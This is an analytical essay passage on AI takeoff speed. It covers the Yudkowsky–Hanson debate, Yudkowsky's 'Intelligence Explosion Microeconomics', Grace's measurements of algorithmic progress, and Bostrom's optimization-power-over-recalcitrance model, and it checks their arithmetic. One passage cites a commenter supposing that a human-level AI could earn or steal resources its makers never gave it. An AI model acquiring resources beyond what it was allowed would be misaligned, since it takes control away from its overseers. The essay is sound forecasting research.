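About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that events had already tested. It concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", though weighing the topics differently could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky gets two of the five points discussed here. He dismissed Cyc, a project to type millions of common-sense facts into a computer by hand, which Hanson had found promising. He also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, while Hanson had leaned slightly the other way.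 The second point looks even stronger now that AI does a substantial part of AI research and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Two developments support Hanson on sharing between AI systems, which bears directly on locality. First, AI designs did settle on a standard, the neural network, and mostly on one type, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers helps with speech, text and images. Second, engineers routinely reuse one network's learned knowledge in another, and can sometimes merge two related networks just by averaging their internal numbers.

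His last argument is for the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The boom in AI began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020. The evidence is less one-sided now than when the retrospective appeared, because better algorithms have driven much of the progress since. But the leading systems still run in huge data centers, and no basement project has come close to them.

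All five points are about how people build AI, not what happens when AI improves itself. The two points about sharing could also become weaker, because researchers spread the key ideas partly by publishing them, and the leading companies now publish much less about their methods. So far, their rivals have usually stayed within months of them. A three-month lead means about 12% more capability if capability doubles every 18 months, but eight times as much if it doubles every month.

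## Yudkowsky's 2013 attempt to pose returns as a research problem

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he hoped would be a more coherent successor to it. He identified the return on cognitive reinvestment as the quantity both sides had been arguing about without measuring. Cognitive reinvestment means using gains in thinking ability to produce further gains. An AI could use its ability to get more computers, run faster or improve its own algorithms, each of which would give it more ability to reinvest. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether an AI could sustain such returns.

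Yudkowsky agreed with Sandberg, who had surveyed models of rapid technological growth and found a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Sandberg thought modeling one might be the hardest problem in the field as well as the most important, since it seems to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least knowing some limit on how capable they can be and how fast they can grow.

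Equations for runaway growth already existed. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published one in which machines with roughly human ability join the computer science community, and computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. In Sandberg's worked example, computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years. If spending on AI initially adds one community's worth of machine researchers per year, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years. The model adds up research capacity, as Hanson's added up labor, but leaves out Good's question of whether a smarter machine can design a still smarter one.

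Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of hard takeoff, conceded that nobody had modeled one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, presented the question as an open problem in its research program in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013). MIRI also set up a private mailing list for technical discussion, and Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the work.

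### Prompt and delayed returns

Yudkowsky again started from the Chicago reactor of 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons. He called this number, k, a return on investment for neutrons. He added that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that he was only starting with a simple process, not arguing by analogy.

This time he paid more attention to delays. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the reactor emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k was 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't sustain itself on prompt neutrons alone. The delay slowed growth enough for Fermi's team to shut the reactor down comfortably after 28 minutes. In a nuclear explosion, k might be about 2.3, and growth doesn't depend on delayed neutrons.

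An AI that improves itself by rewriting its code benefits quickly. If every further gain requires a new chip factory, k may still be above one, but growth can't go much faster than construction. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff therefore requires both a k well above one and short rounds. A constant k above one with rounds of equal length gives ordinary exponential growth, like the m = 1 case of the feedback equation.

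Fermi had calculated that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to predict an AI's growth that precisely, because nobody understood the space of possible thinking algorithms as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He hoped to settle the cruder questions of whether k could be above one and whether it could be far above one.

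### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky described three scenarios as points on a spectrum. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. The argument for a fizzle is that most problems have exponentially many possible solutions, so equal steps in performance take exponentially more computing power. This is the logarithmic case from the start of the report, in which an AI invests 1,000 units of work in itself and reinvestment raises its return only from 6.908 to 6.915, a tenth of one percent. To double the first return, the AI would have to invest a million units.

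The returns level off partly because the AI invests its thousand units of work only once. If it instead kept working at a rate equal to its ability, it would need about 137 units of time to bring its total work to 2,000, which would raise its ability from 6.9 to 7.6. The next gain of the same size would take about 250 units of time. Progress would never stop, but it would slow so much that "fizzle" would still be a fair name.

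In Yudkowsky's version of this world, engineers can build an AI as capable as John von Neumann, but scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and people remain cheaper to employ. Faster chips bring so little benefit that Intel stops building factories for them. The economic part of this scenario already looks wrong, since AI companies use AI to write most of their code.

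In the "intelligence combustion", the view he loosely attributed to Hanson, k is slightly above one. People have reinvested their discoveries for centuries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, so perhaps an economy that includes AIs will also grow exponentially, but faster.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above one and the returns are prompt. Yudkowsky supports this scenario with his 2008 argument that an AI could use its discoveries to redesign its own mind, which people never could.

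### What a hard takeoff supposes

Yudkowsky listed what someone has to believe about returns to expect a hard takeoff:

- An AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
- It can make large gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories.
- It can keep reinvesting these gains until it is vastly better than people at solving problems.
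- It can turn this ability into great power in the real world, starting from existing human technology.

He expected an AI to prefer quick investments even when each one is small. An investment that returns 0.1% in an hour would multiply the AI's resources about 6,300 times in a year if the AI could repeat it every hour. That is better than a chip factory that multiplies them a hundredfold in the same time. For this reason, he no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much in an intelligence explosion, although he had used it in his 2008 example of researchers who reach infinite speed within 36 months.

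The proviso matters because if each hourly gain is 0.1% smaller than the one before, the AI improves by a total factor of only about 2.7, even if it continues forever. The list therefore depends most on the belief that reinvestment can continue, and most of Yudkowsky's historical evidence is about whether it can.

Yudkowsky was also less definite about speed than in 2008, when he expected weeks or hours. He now allowed that an AI might take months or years, or only days or seconds, to go from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence.

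### What human evolution can show

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that evolution didn't need ten times as long for each further step toward human intelligence. In 2013, he compared fossil species separated by gaps of about 3.2 million and then 1.8 million years, and addressed the objection that the steps may not have been the same size. He replied that brain size, tools and other evidence seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, but admitted that this was hard to quantify.

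He also argued from the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that improves an animal's fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 770 generations. A mutation a tenth as useful is a tenth as likely to spread and takes ten times as long. If each new mutation had helped hominids much less than the last, the evolution of their brains would have nearly stopped.

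This is better evidence than the intervals between fossils, but it limits how much the gains in fitness could have fallen, rather than the gains in thinking ability. An animal only slightly cleverer than its rivals may get much more food or many more mates. Yudkowsky acknowledged that sexual selection could exaggerate small differences in this way. This effect does not help an AI improve its own code.

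Yudkowsky also argued that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none dominates the rest because of its poison, whereas humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence. But humans had close competitors until fairly recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and their disappearance explains part of the current gap between us and other species.

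The gap could also come from a threshold that a species crosses only once. Language let people build on each other's discoveries, which helps explain why humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. If most of our advantage comes from accumulated knowledge, a better brain might help an AI much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. Yudkowsky replied that we may be only 1% of the way across this threshold, since people can't copy skills directly into each other's heads. He granted, though, that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit.

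He also considered whether the path to human intelligence looks easy only because we are the ones who completed it. Suppose that thousands of people each have five hours to open five locks, and that each lock takes longer than five hours on average. The few who open all five will usually have spent similar amounts of time on each, even if some locks are ten times harder than others. By this reasoning, extremely improbable steps in evolution should be spread widely over Earth's history, and the step from ape to human was too quick to be one of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the step depended on a hidden lucky break, but it doesn't measure how fast ordinary difficulty was rising.

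### From evolution to engineering

To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky had to relate what is hard for evolution to what is hard for engineers. He proposed that every stage should be easier for engineers than for evolution. For example, evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work toward it.

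Even if that is right, it doesn't determine the engineers' returns. Suppose that three successive steps took evolution 100 units of effort each and take engineers 1, 10 and 90. The engineers need less effort than evolution at every step, but their third step still takes 90 times as much effort as their first.

Yudkowsky recognized this possibility but said he would be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since the two species share most of their brain design and evolution needed far longer for the earlier part. He thought such an outcome would require a special irregularity in the relationship between what is difficult for evolution and what is difficult for human engineers. This irregularity seems less special than he suggests, because engineers deliberately do the easy things first.

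AI has since become good at language, programming and mathematics without first reaching anything like the general ability of *Homo erectus*, so we can't tell from the fossil record which stage comes next. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this when he wrote that if the second stage turned out to be slow, he would conclude that people had matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* by some method that didn't extend to human abilities.

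### Larger brains and better algorithms

Yudkowsky warned against using the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains to measure how intelligence grows with brain size, because he thought most of the difference between the species lies in how their brains work. His conclusion was about size and design together.

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking has little benefit, selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

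For AI, this suggests that better algorithms can make additional computers more valuable. Having more computers can also make it more worthwhile to improve the algorithms. Yudkowsky's example was an innovation that costs $1 million and makes a company 1% more productive, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. He thought a stalled AI might therefore take off when someone ran it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware.

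The brain evidence counts against the claim that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough. But it doesn't show how large the return on either size or algorithms is. Larger brains also make births more difficult, a problem with no equivalent in a data center. And brains stopped growing at some point, so Yudkowsky accepted that the return on size, or on thinking itself, may have fallen recently.

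### Chess programs and computer chips

Chess gives much cleaner data. A fixed program makes a steady Elo gain with each doubling of computing power, which is the pattern that supporters of the fizzle expect. But programs also improve. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program rated 3,202 that ran on about a fifth of the computing power. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them.

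MIRI followed this up later the same year with Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). It described the project's purpose as shedding light on the questions in Yudkowsky's report (*“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*). Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with roughly half of the gain due to hardware. Across the six areas she studied, the gains from better algorithms were usually 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

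These figures show that software can keep improving for a long time, mostly without large jumps. They don't show the return on research, because that also depends on how much work went into each improvement, which Grace found much harder to measure than the improvements themselves. A programmer may work on chess part-time and borrow half of their ideas from other people. Steady progress of 50 points a year would mean steady returns if the number of programmers stayed the same, but falling returns if it doubled.

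Grace suggested that anyone asking whether self-improvement will accelerate should probably measure the output on the same scale as the input. Elo points don't meet this condition, because no amount of chess skill lets a program write a better chess program.

Data on chips come closer to measuring both. Yudkowsky noted that Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, and that the power of its chips had grown exponentially at a faster rate. If returns had been logarithmic, exponential spending would have produced only linear improvement. Thorstad's later figures for chips are similar, implying about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of research effort.

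This is Yudkowsky's strongest evidence against the fizzle, but it depends on what counts as the input. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a blog post on the economics of intelligence, notes that costs in many industries fall as total production accumulates. On this view, Moore's Law partly reflects the growing total of chips produced. In a range of industries with exponentially falling costs, production took less time to double than costs took to halve, so costs fell by less than half with each doubling of accumulated production. Chips also benefited from discoveries in other industries, and Intel's budget doesn't include the cost of those discoveries.

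Another weakness in the step from chips to AI is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make the AI that runs on it twice as good at research. The record is therefore evidence about how readily research improves chips, but it provides little evidence about how readily better chips improve an AI's research ability.

### More minds, faster minds and better minds

Yudkowsky turned his objection to Hanson's economy of copied workers into a ranking of ways to use extra computing power. He expected the smallest return from more minds, a larger one from bigger or faster minds, and the largest from better-designed minds.

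His reasons were mostly general. One fast processor can do the work of several slow ones in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for others. Ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the normal size would probably get less done. He also repeated his point that a group of chimpanzees can't match a human. In a footnote, he admitted that he had said this "with considerable handwaving" and asked whether the reader really thought it was false.

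The claim may well be true, but it only ranks better design above greater numbers, without giving the size of the difference. If, for the same money, doubling the number of minds raises output by 50% and improving their design raises it by 60%, the ranking holds but hardly matters. The comparison with chimpanzees is also extreme, and a slightly better design may be worth less than a thousand more copies of the current one.

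Yudkowsky's most concrete evidence on how much adding people helps was a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played against the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several strong young players advising them. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how badly people combine their abilities, but he later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which weakened the evidence substantially.

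Science is a larger example. The number of scientists and papers has grown exponentially, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thought the most plausible explanation was that human institutions waste additional researchers. Funding goes to the wrong people, and a few leaders in each field get the available fame, so others may have no reason to attempt anything ambitious. A single AI spread over more hardware might avoid these problems.

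Yudkowsky also considered the other explanation, that scientific problems get harder about as fast as the number of scientists grows. This would count against his theory, because an AI would face the same problems. Much of the disagreement about returns depends on which explanation is right. He offered no test that could distinguish them, and he admitted that the sociology of science wasn't his field.

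Yudkowsky was more careful about speed than about numbers. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their work is held up more often by researchers' need to think and sleep than by a lack of equipment. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking twice as fast might only frustrate them. He accepted that slow instruments and machinery could hold back an otherwise explosive process, as the delayed neutrons did in the reactor.

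### Trends and their causes

Yudkowsky uses an argument from the economist Robert Lucas to answer the many people who would rather extend a trend than guess at what produces it. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve, but they had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect it, and the relationship changed. Lucas argued in 1976 that observed trends may not hold when their causes change, so a forecaster should model the causes, or "microfoundations".

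Moore's Law was Yudkowsky's main example. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of computing power continued at the same pace after a $1,000 computer matched a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backward. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so different engineers should produce a different trend. Minds a million times faster than ours could fit all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing into about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that such minds would still need 18 months to double the power of their chips.

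He also complained that people who rely on past trends choose different ones. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry, and an online critic chose the string of failed predictions of a new world. Yudkowsky saw no way to decide between them without asking what caused each trend.

This is a good objection to simple extrapolation, but it doesn't show that progress will speed up, or how large the change will be. Yudkowsky had separate reasons for expecting faster progress, and it is difficult to see how smarter researchers could slow research down. The size of the speedup is much less clear, since even minds a million times faster might spend most of their time waiting for a factory.

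Lucas's objection applies to Yudkowsky's own evidence too. Natural selection improved hominid brains and people improved chess programs, so neither trend has to continue when an AI improves itself. Yudkowsky tried to get around this by looking for deeper relationships that stay the same whoever does the improving, such as how much intelligence a given amount of optimization produces. But he conceded that such relationships are hard to observe directly, and that complicated models are hard to fit when data are scarce.

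### Three steps toward a model

Yudkowsky proposed that researchers make these arguments formal in three steps:

1. Take one person's view and write it as curves that relate investment to output. State which past observations are supposed to rule out which curves, so that anyone can calculate what the view implies.
2. Put several people's views into a common format. Compile a table of the assumptions that lead to each outcome and the historical evidence that might count against them.
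3. Define a range of curves broad enough to include something like the truth, and give the simpler ones more weight. Adjust the weights to fit history, and use the result to calculate the probability of each outcome.

Yudkowsky thought the whole project would be at least as large as a PhD thesis. He expected even the last step to give crude answers to a handful of questions, and thought early attempts would probably end in "Dunno." He hoped for a reliable yes or no on whether an AI could take off, and joked that nobody should expect a rate of "120,000 nanofooms per second."

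Nobody seems to have completed the project. Yudkowsky didn't complete the first step even for his own view, which he defended in words with occasional calculations. Grace's report collected some of the history that such a model would need, but mostly without the inputs. Later growth models cover part of the first two steps, since they include the return as a parameter and show how the outcome depends on it. That parameter is usually estimated from recent research data. The third step would require a single model that takes account of evolution, chess and chips.

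The lack of a model didn't make Yudkowsky doubt his conclusion. He said he would trust his arguments about growth curves less if there weren't also a simpler version: "Smart minds build even smarter minds." But that sentence is true of every row in the first table of growth curves, including the slowest.

### Whether history rules out the alternatives

Yudkowsky's better defense is that he doesn't need to know the exact curve. He believed that "our historical experiences falsify most regular growth curves" that don't lead to an explosion. If every plausible curve leads to an explosion, we can reliably predict one without knowing which curve is right. This is a sound form of argument, and we use it when we predict that a dropped glass will fall without knowing its weight.

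Sandberg had doubted that data on past technological and economic growth could either support or refute an intelligence explosion, because such data describe a process already under way. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this problem by using history to choose between possible causes of growth instead of extrapolating past growth.

A simple family of curves can test whether that works. Let W be all the optimization that has gone into a mind so far, and let its intelligence be W^b. Natural selection adds to W from outside. An AI that improves itself adds to W at a rate equal to its own intelligence. Both W and intelligence start at 1:

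| b | Intelligence under constant natural selection | Intelligence of a self-improving AI | Time for the AI to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises ever more slowly | rises in a straight line | 198 |
| 0.8 | rises slightly more slowly over time | each doubling takes 19% longer | 10.8 |
| 1 | rises in a straight line | doubles at regular intervals | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | rises slightly faster over time | becomes infinite at time 5 | 2.7 |

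Yudkowsky thought human evolution looked like a straight line or a moderate acceleration. That would point to the last two rows if the pressure on brains had been constant, but he thought it had almost certainly increased. Suppose intelligence rose with time to the power 1.2, while accumulated selection rose with time to the power 1.5. Then b is 1.2 divided by 1.5, or 0.8, and the AI's percentage growth rate gradually falls. Nobody knows the real powers well enough to tell whether b is 0.8 or 1.2.

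His evidence therefore counts strongly against the fizzle but only weakly against combustion. It makes logarithmic returns hard to believe, and it gives little reason to expect difficulty to rise sharply exactly at the human level. It doesn't rule out smooth curves with mildly diminishing returns, which are no more irregular than the curves he preferred.

Knowing the correct b would still not tell us how fast the AI improves. One unit of time in the table is how long the AI, at its starting level, would need to repeat all the work that had gone into making it. If that unit is a week, the AI with b = 0.8 becomes a hundred times as intelligent in under three months, which almost anyone would call an explosion. If the unit is ten years, the AI with b = 1.2 takes 27 years to reach the same level.

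## Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom discussed the speed of takeoff in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a year after Yudkowsky's report. He uses a single fraction, effort divided by difficulty, where Yudkowsky had hoped for a family of curves that researchers could test against history. Most of the chapter considers how large the effort and the difficulty are likely to be once machines reach the human level.

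Bostrom first defines where takeoff starts and ends. It starts when a machine matches the general ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. Later the machine matches the combined ability of all humanity. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is far beyond that combined ability.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments can try policies and replace the ones that fail. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people can use the institutions and security systems they already have but can't build new ones in time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on what people prepared beforehand.

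Bostrom admits that a fast takeoff sounds fanciful. The farming and industrial revolutions took at least decades, and no change of that size has ever happened within hours. He still expects that a takeoff, if one comes, "will likely be explosive".

### Effort divided by difficulty

His equation is

dI/dt = O / R

I stands for the system's intelligence, O for the optimization power that people and machines apply to raising it, and R for recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If 100 units of effort a year raise the system's intelligence by 20 points a year, its recalcitrance is 5. If the same effort later raises it by only 10 points a year, recalcitrance has risen to 10.

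Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "optimization power" to mean different things. Yudkowsky means an ability to hit small targets, while Bostrom means the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving one particular system. A superhuman AI that spends the year on malaria drugs has enormous optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense but contributes nothing to Bostrom's O. Yudkowsky had split an optimizer's speed into three parts. Recalcitrance corresponds roughly to one of them, the supply of nearby improvements, and O combines the other two, the resources and the efficiency of the search.

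Because O is an amount of effort, Bostrom can add it up:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The three parts of optimization power are the AI's work on itself, its developers' work, and any outside work that benefits it, such as better chips and published research. Adding them together requires weighting work by quality, for example by deciding how many ordinary researchers equal one brilliant one. Yudkowsky and Hanson had spent much of their debate disagreeing about these weights, and Bostrom's phrase "quality-weighted" doesn't specify them.

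### How hard each route is

Bostrom goes through the routes to greater intelligence one by one. His verdicts are in words, with only a few rough numbers:

| Route | Recalcitrance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diet and public health | high and rising | most countries have already dealt with the worst deficiencies |
| Drugs | may fall before it rises | researchers have hardly tried to enhance healthy brains |
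| Genetic selection | falls, then rises | embryo selection beats selective breeding, but the best existing gene variants run out |
| Brain implants | very high at first | linking a computer closely to the cortex is hard |
| Organizations and networks | high, or moderate for the internet | a vast effort yields perhaps a couple of percent a year |
| Brain emulation | drops after the first success, then rises | making the first one takes new scanning technology, while improving it takes only software |
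| AI algorithms | hard to predict, possibly very low | a single missing insight might be holding everything up |
| AI content | very low if the AI has yet to read what people have written | machines read fast |
| Hardware | not very high | money buys computers quickly |

Bostrom rules out a rapid takeoff through biology partly because genetically selected children take years to grow up. That is a good reason, but his equation has no term for delays. Waiting 20 years for a child to become a scientist takes no extra effort, and more effort would hardly shorten the wait. The same is true of waiting for a chip factory to be built or a six-month experiment to finish. Anyone using the equation has to count such delays as recalcitrance, even though doubling optimization power halves the time needed to overcome ordinary difficulty and doesn't shorten a delay.

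Bostrom is most specific about emulations. The first one may require hundreds of high-throughput scanning machines and great advances in interpreting images of brain tissue. Recalcitrance then falls, because programmers can add neurons to parts of the simulated cortex and see what happens, make the code more efficient, or scan people with other talents. Managers can also learn to organize workers whom they can copy, reset and run at different speeds. Eventually the easy gains run out and recalcitrance rises again. Politics could raise it if emulations win limits on copying, or lower it if competition overrides such limits.

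Bostrom gives three arguments about AI algorithms. The first is that programmers might lack one key insight for years while they get everything else working, so that finding it makes the AI leap from below the human level to far above it. The second is that people might fail to notice progress below the human level, because a mouse-like AI and a chimpanzee-like AI would both seem dumb to them. The third imagines an AI that has a specialized part and a general part and uses whichever does better. Suppose the specialized part solves 50% of problems, and the general part solves 10% and gains ten percentage points a year. The AI's score stays at 50% for four years, then climbs ten points a year.

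Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter, objects that two of these arguments explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why it would be low. She is right, since the general part in the example improves at the same pace throughout, although anyone watching only the total score would still be unpleasantly surprised. Finding the missing insight would make the problem easier. But Grace notes that this rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project, including all the biological ones that Bostrom considers hard.

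### Overhangs

Even if algorithms are hard to improve, an AI might gain a lot from existing resources that nobody has put to use yet. Bostrom calls such a stock of resources an overhang.

In a hardware overhang, the world has enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of the first human-level AI, or to run it very fast. If the AI fits on a personal computer, its owners could give it thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. Custom chips might multiply that by another 10 to 100. If the AI already needs a supercomputer, scaling it up would cost far more, and Bostrom acknowledges that this may be the case.

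Bostrom's content overhang is the stock of human writing. He imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. Within a few weeks, it would master the Library of Congress and know more than any person. He also mentions an algorithm overhang, meaning existing designs that lack only a machine able to use them, but considers this less likely. His one good example is neural networks, which researchers set aside because they needed too much computation, until graphics chips made them practical.

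Grace asks why a machine that reads so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the machine's developers should have bought it already. One commenter on her post answered that weaker machines might be unable to read at all, but conceded that one would then have to explain why reading ability arrives so suddenly. The commenter also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources its makers never had. This would help a small team with little money much more than a project with a government's budget.

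Grace's expectation has held up well, because developers were already using human writing and huge data centers when their models were far below the human level. Some of the hardware overhang remains, since a data center large enough to train a model can then run a great many copies of it.

An overhang also gives only a one-time gain. Suppose growth is exponential and a hardware overhang suddenly makes an AI a thousand times more capable. That saves about ten doublings, or 15 years if each takes 18 months, but the next doubling still takes 18 months. Whether greater capability speeds up later progress depends on the exponent m, with or without an overhang.

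### Why effort should grow

Bostrom's case depends only partly on low recalcitrance. He argues that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose moderately, as long as optimization power grew quickly enough. He expects optimization power to grow in two stages.

In the first stage, people still do most of the work of improving the machine. A human-level machine attracts money, computers and talented researchers, especially if its arrival is unexpected, though some of the new effort may go to rival projects.

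The second stage begins at what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, the effort going into improving it rises in proportion to its ability. If growth needs no new factories, he thinks the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios.

Grace found the case for a fast takeoff weak. With the overhangs probably used up, she argues, it depends on a huge increase in optimization power, and Bostrom never indicates how large he expects the increase to be or where the crossover lies. Promising projects attract attention and money all the time without any of them coming to supply as much of their own inputs as the rest of the world does. She reconstructs the chapter as ten steps, filling in assumptions that Bostrom seems to need, including that recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.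 The step she considers most controversial is that rapid progress before the crossover either is already explosive or brings the crossover close.

She uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The total gain is also limited, because even instant search would save only 0.5% of their time. If Google ran its employees' whole working lives, from driving to organizing their thoughts, a 10% improvement in everything might make them nearly 10% more productive, and the company would then have reached the crossover.

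An AI company today is much closer to this than Google was in 2014, since its product writes most of its code. That weakens her comparison with ordinary projects. But Bostrom's crossover requires the system to supply more than half of the total effort to improve it, weighted by quality, and writing code is only part of that effort. People choosing which experiments to run could also account for much of it.

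### The boxed derivation

Bostrom works out two cases in a box. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is a constant k and the AI does all the work itself, so O = I. Then

dI/dt = I / k

and I = A × e^(t/k), where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, the m = 1 case of the feedback equation, with a = 1/k. If k is one year, intelligence doubles every 8.3 months.

The other case starts with people doing the work. Their effort is a steady c, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which Bostrom considers roughly in line with the history of chips and software. Steady effort can produce exponential growth only if improvement keeps getting easier, so recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. Before the crossover this gives

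dI/dt = c / (1/I) = c × I

At the crossover the AI's own effort equals c, so the total doubles. After that,

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

In the solution, intelligence reaches level I at 18 × log₂(2I / (c + I)) months after the crossover. Setting I = 2c gives 7.5 months for the next doubling, as Bostrom states, and letting I grow without limit gives exactly 18 months. His remaining figure, a thousandfold gain within 17.9 months, is slightly off. The formula gives 17.97 months for that gain, and a gain of only about 260-fold at 17.9 months. Capability therefore rises from about 260 to 1,000 times its crossover level in about two days. Bostrom adds that physical limits would intervene before intelligence became infinite.

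In this setup, the AI's help is left out until the crossover and then added all at once, so the doubling time drops straight from 18 months to 7.5. If its help counts from the beginning, the last three doublings before the crossover take 15.3, 13.3 and 10.5 months, and the next three take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7. The infinity comes at the same date, but people see more than three years of acceleration before the machine does half the work.

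The box also assumes steady effort. The chip industry kept up its pace by spending more and more, as Bostrom concedes in an endnote, so recalcitrance fell less than the box implies. The correction is small. With Thorstad's figures, under which research effort rose by 14% per doubling, recalcitrance falls as I^(−0.81) instead of 1/I, and the exponent after the crossover is 1.81 instead of 2. Growth still becomes infinite in finite time. The choice to measure intelligence by computing power matters far more.

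Even this example, the more explosive of the two, is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, since it lasts about a year and a half from the crossover. A takeoff lasting hours or days also requires a much faster starting pace or a large overhang.

### When improvement gets harder

The box omits the case in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence, which is the case a defender of fast takeoff most needs to rule out. Let R be proportional to I^q. While steady outside effort dominates, the exponent m is −q. Once the AI does nearly all the work, m is 1 − q. The crossover therefore adds exactly one to the exponent, whatever the recalcitrance curve. That is a large change, but whether it produces an explosion depends on the earlier value of m.

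The table applies Bostrom's starting conditions to several curves. At the crossover the AI supplies half the effort, outside effort stays fixed from then on, and the outside effort alone would be enough to sustain a pace of one doubling per 18 months at that moment:

| What each doubling of intelligence does to recalcitrance | q | m once the AI does nearly all the work | Time from the crossover to a thousandfold gain |
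|---|---|---|---|
| halves it | −1 | 2 | 18 months |
| leaves it unchanged | 0 | 1 | 13 years |
| raises it by 7% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 years |
| raises it by 41% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 129 years |
| doubles it | 1 | 0 | about 2,100 years |

Bostrom writes that a fast or moderate takeoff is a real possibility even if recalcitrance is constant or slightly increasing. This requires the AI to be improving much faster than chips did by the time it reaches the crossover. If it is doubling every 18 months at that point, a thousandfold gain takes 13 years with constant recalcitrance and 20 years if recalcitrance rises by only 7% per doubling. If it is doubling every month, the gain takes about nine months with constant recalcitrance, but still well over a century for the case in the last row.

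Growth to infinity requires q below zero as well as the feedback loop. In other words, the machine must get easier to improve as it gets smarter, even without counting its greater skill as a researcher. Bostrom gives reasons to expect recalcitrance to fall in this way near the human level. He gives fewer reasons to expect the fall to continue through ten further doublings, and in his own account of emulations, recalcitrance rises again once people have found the obvious improvements.

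Some researchers expected recalcitrance to rise much more steeply. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who saw good mathematical reasons why AI might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio thought this might also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. He called his view an informed guess and thought nobody could offer more.

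### A definition that always balances

Grace calls the equation "true by definition". Bostrom explains that someone who knew how much effort went into a system, and how fast the system improved, could calculate its recalcitrance. But if recalcitrance is calculated this way, the equation holds whatever the effort and the rate of improvement. Economists have a similar identity, in which the amount of money multiplied by its velocity equals total spending. No observation can refute that identity, because velocity is defined as total spending divided by the amount of money.

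One of Grace's own examples shows the difficulty. She looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis. The rate of technical progress hardly changed, and some of the graphs were almost straight lines. The equation fits even this apparent evidence against the idea that more effort brings faster progress, because if effort triples and the rate of progress stays the same, recalcitrance has tripled.

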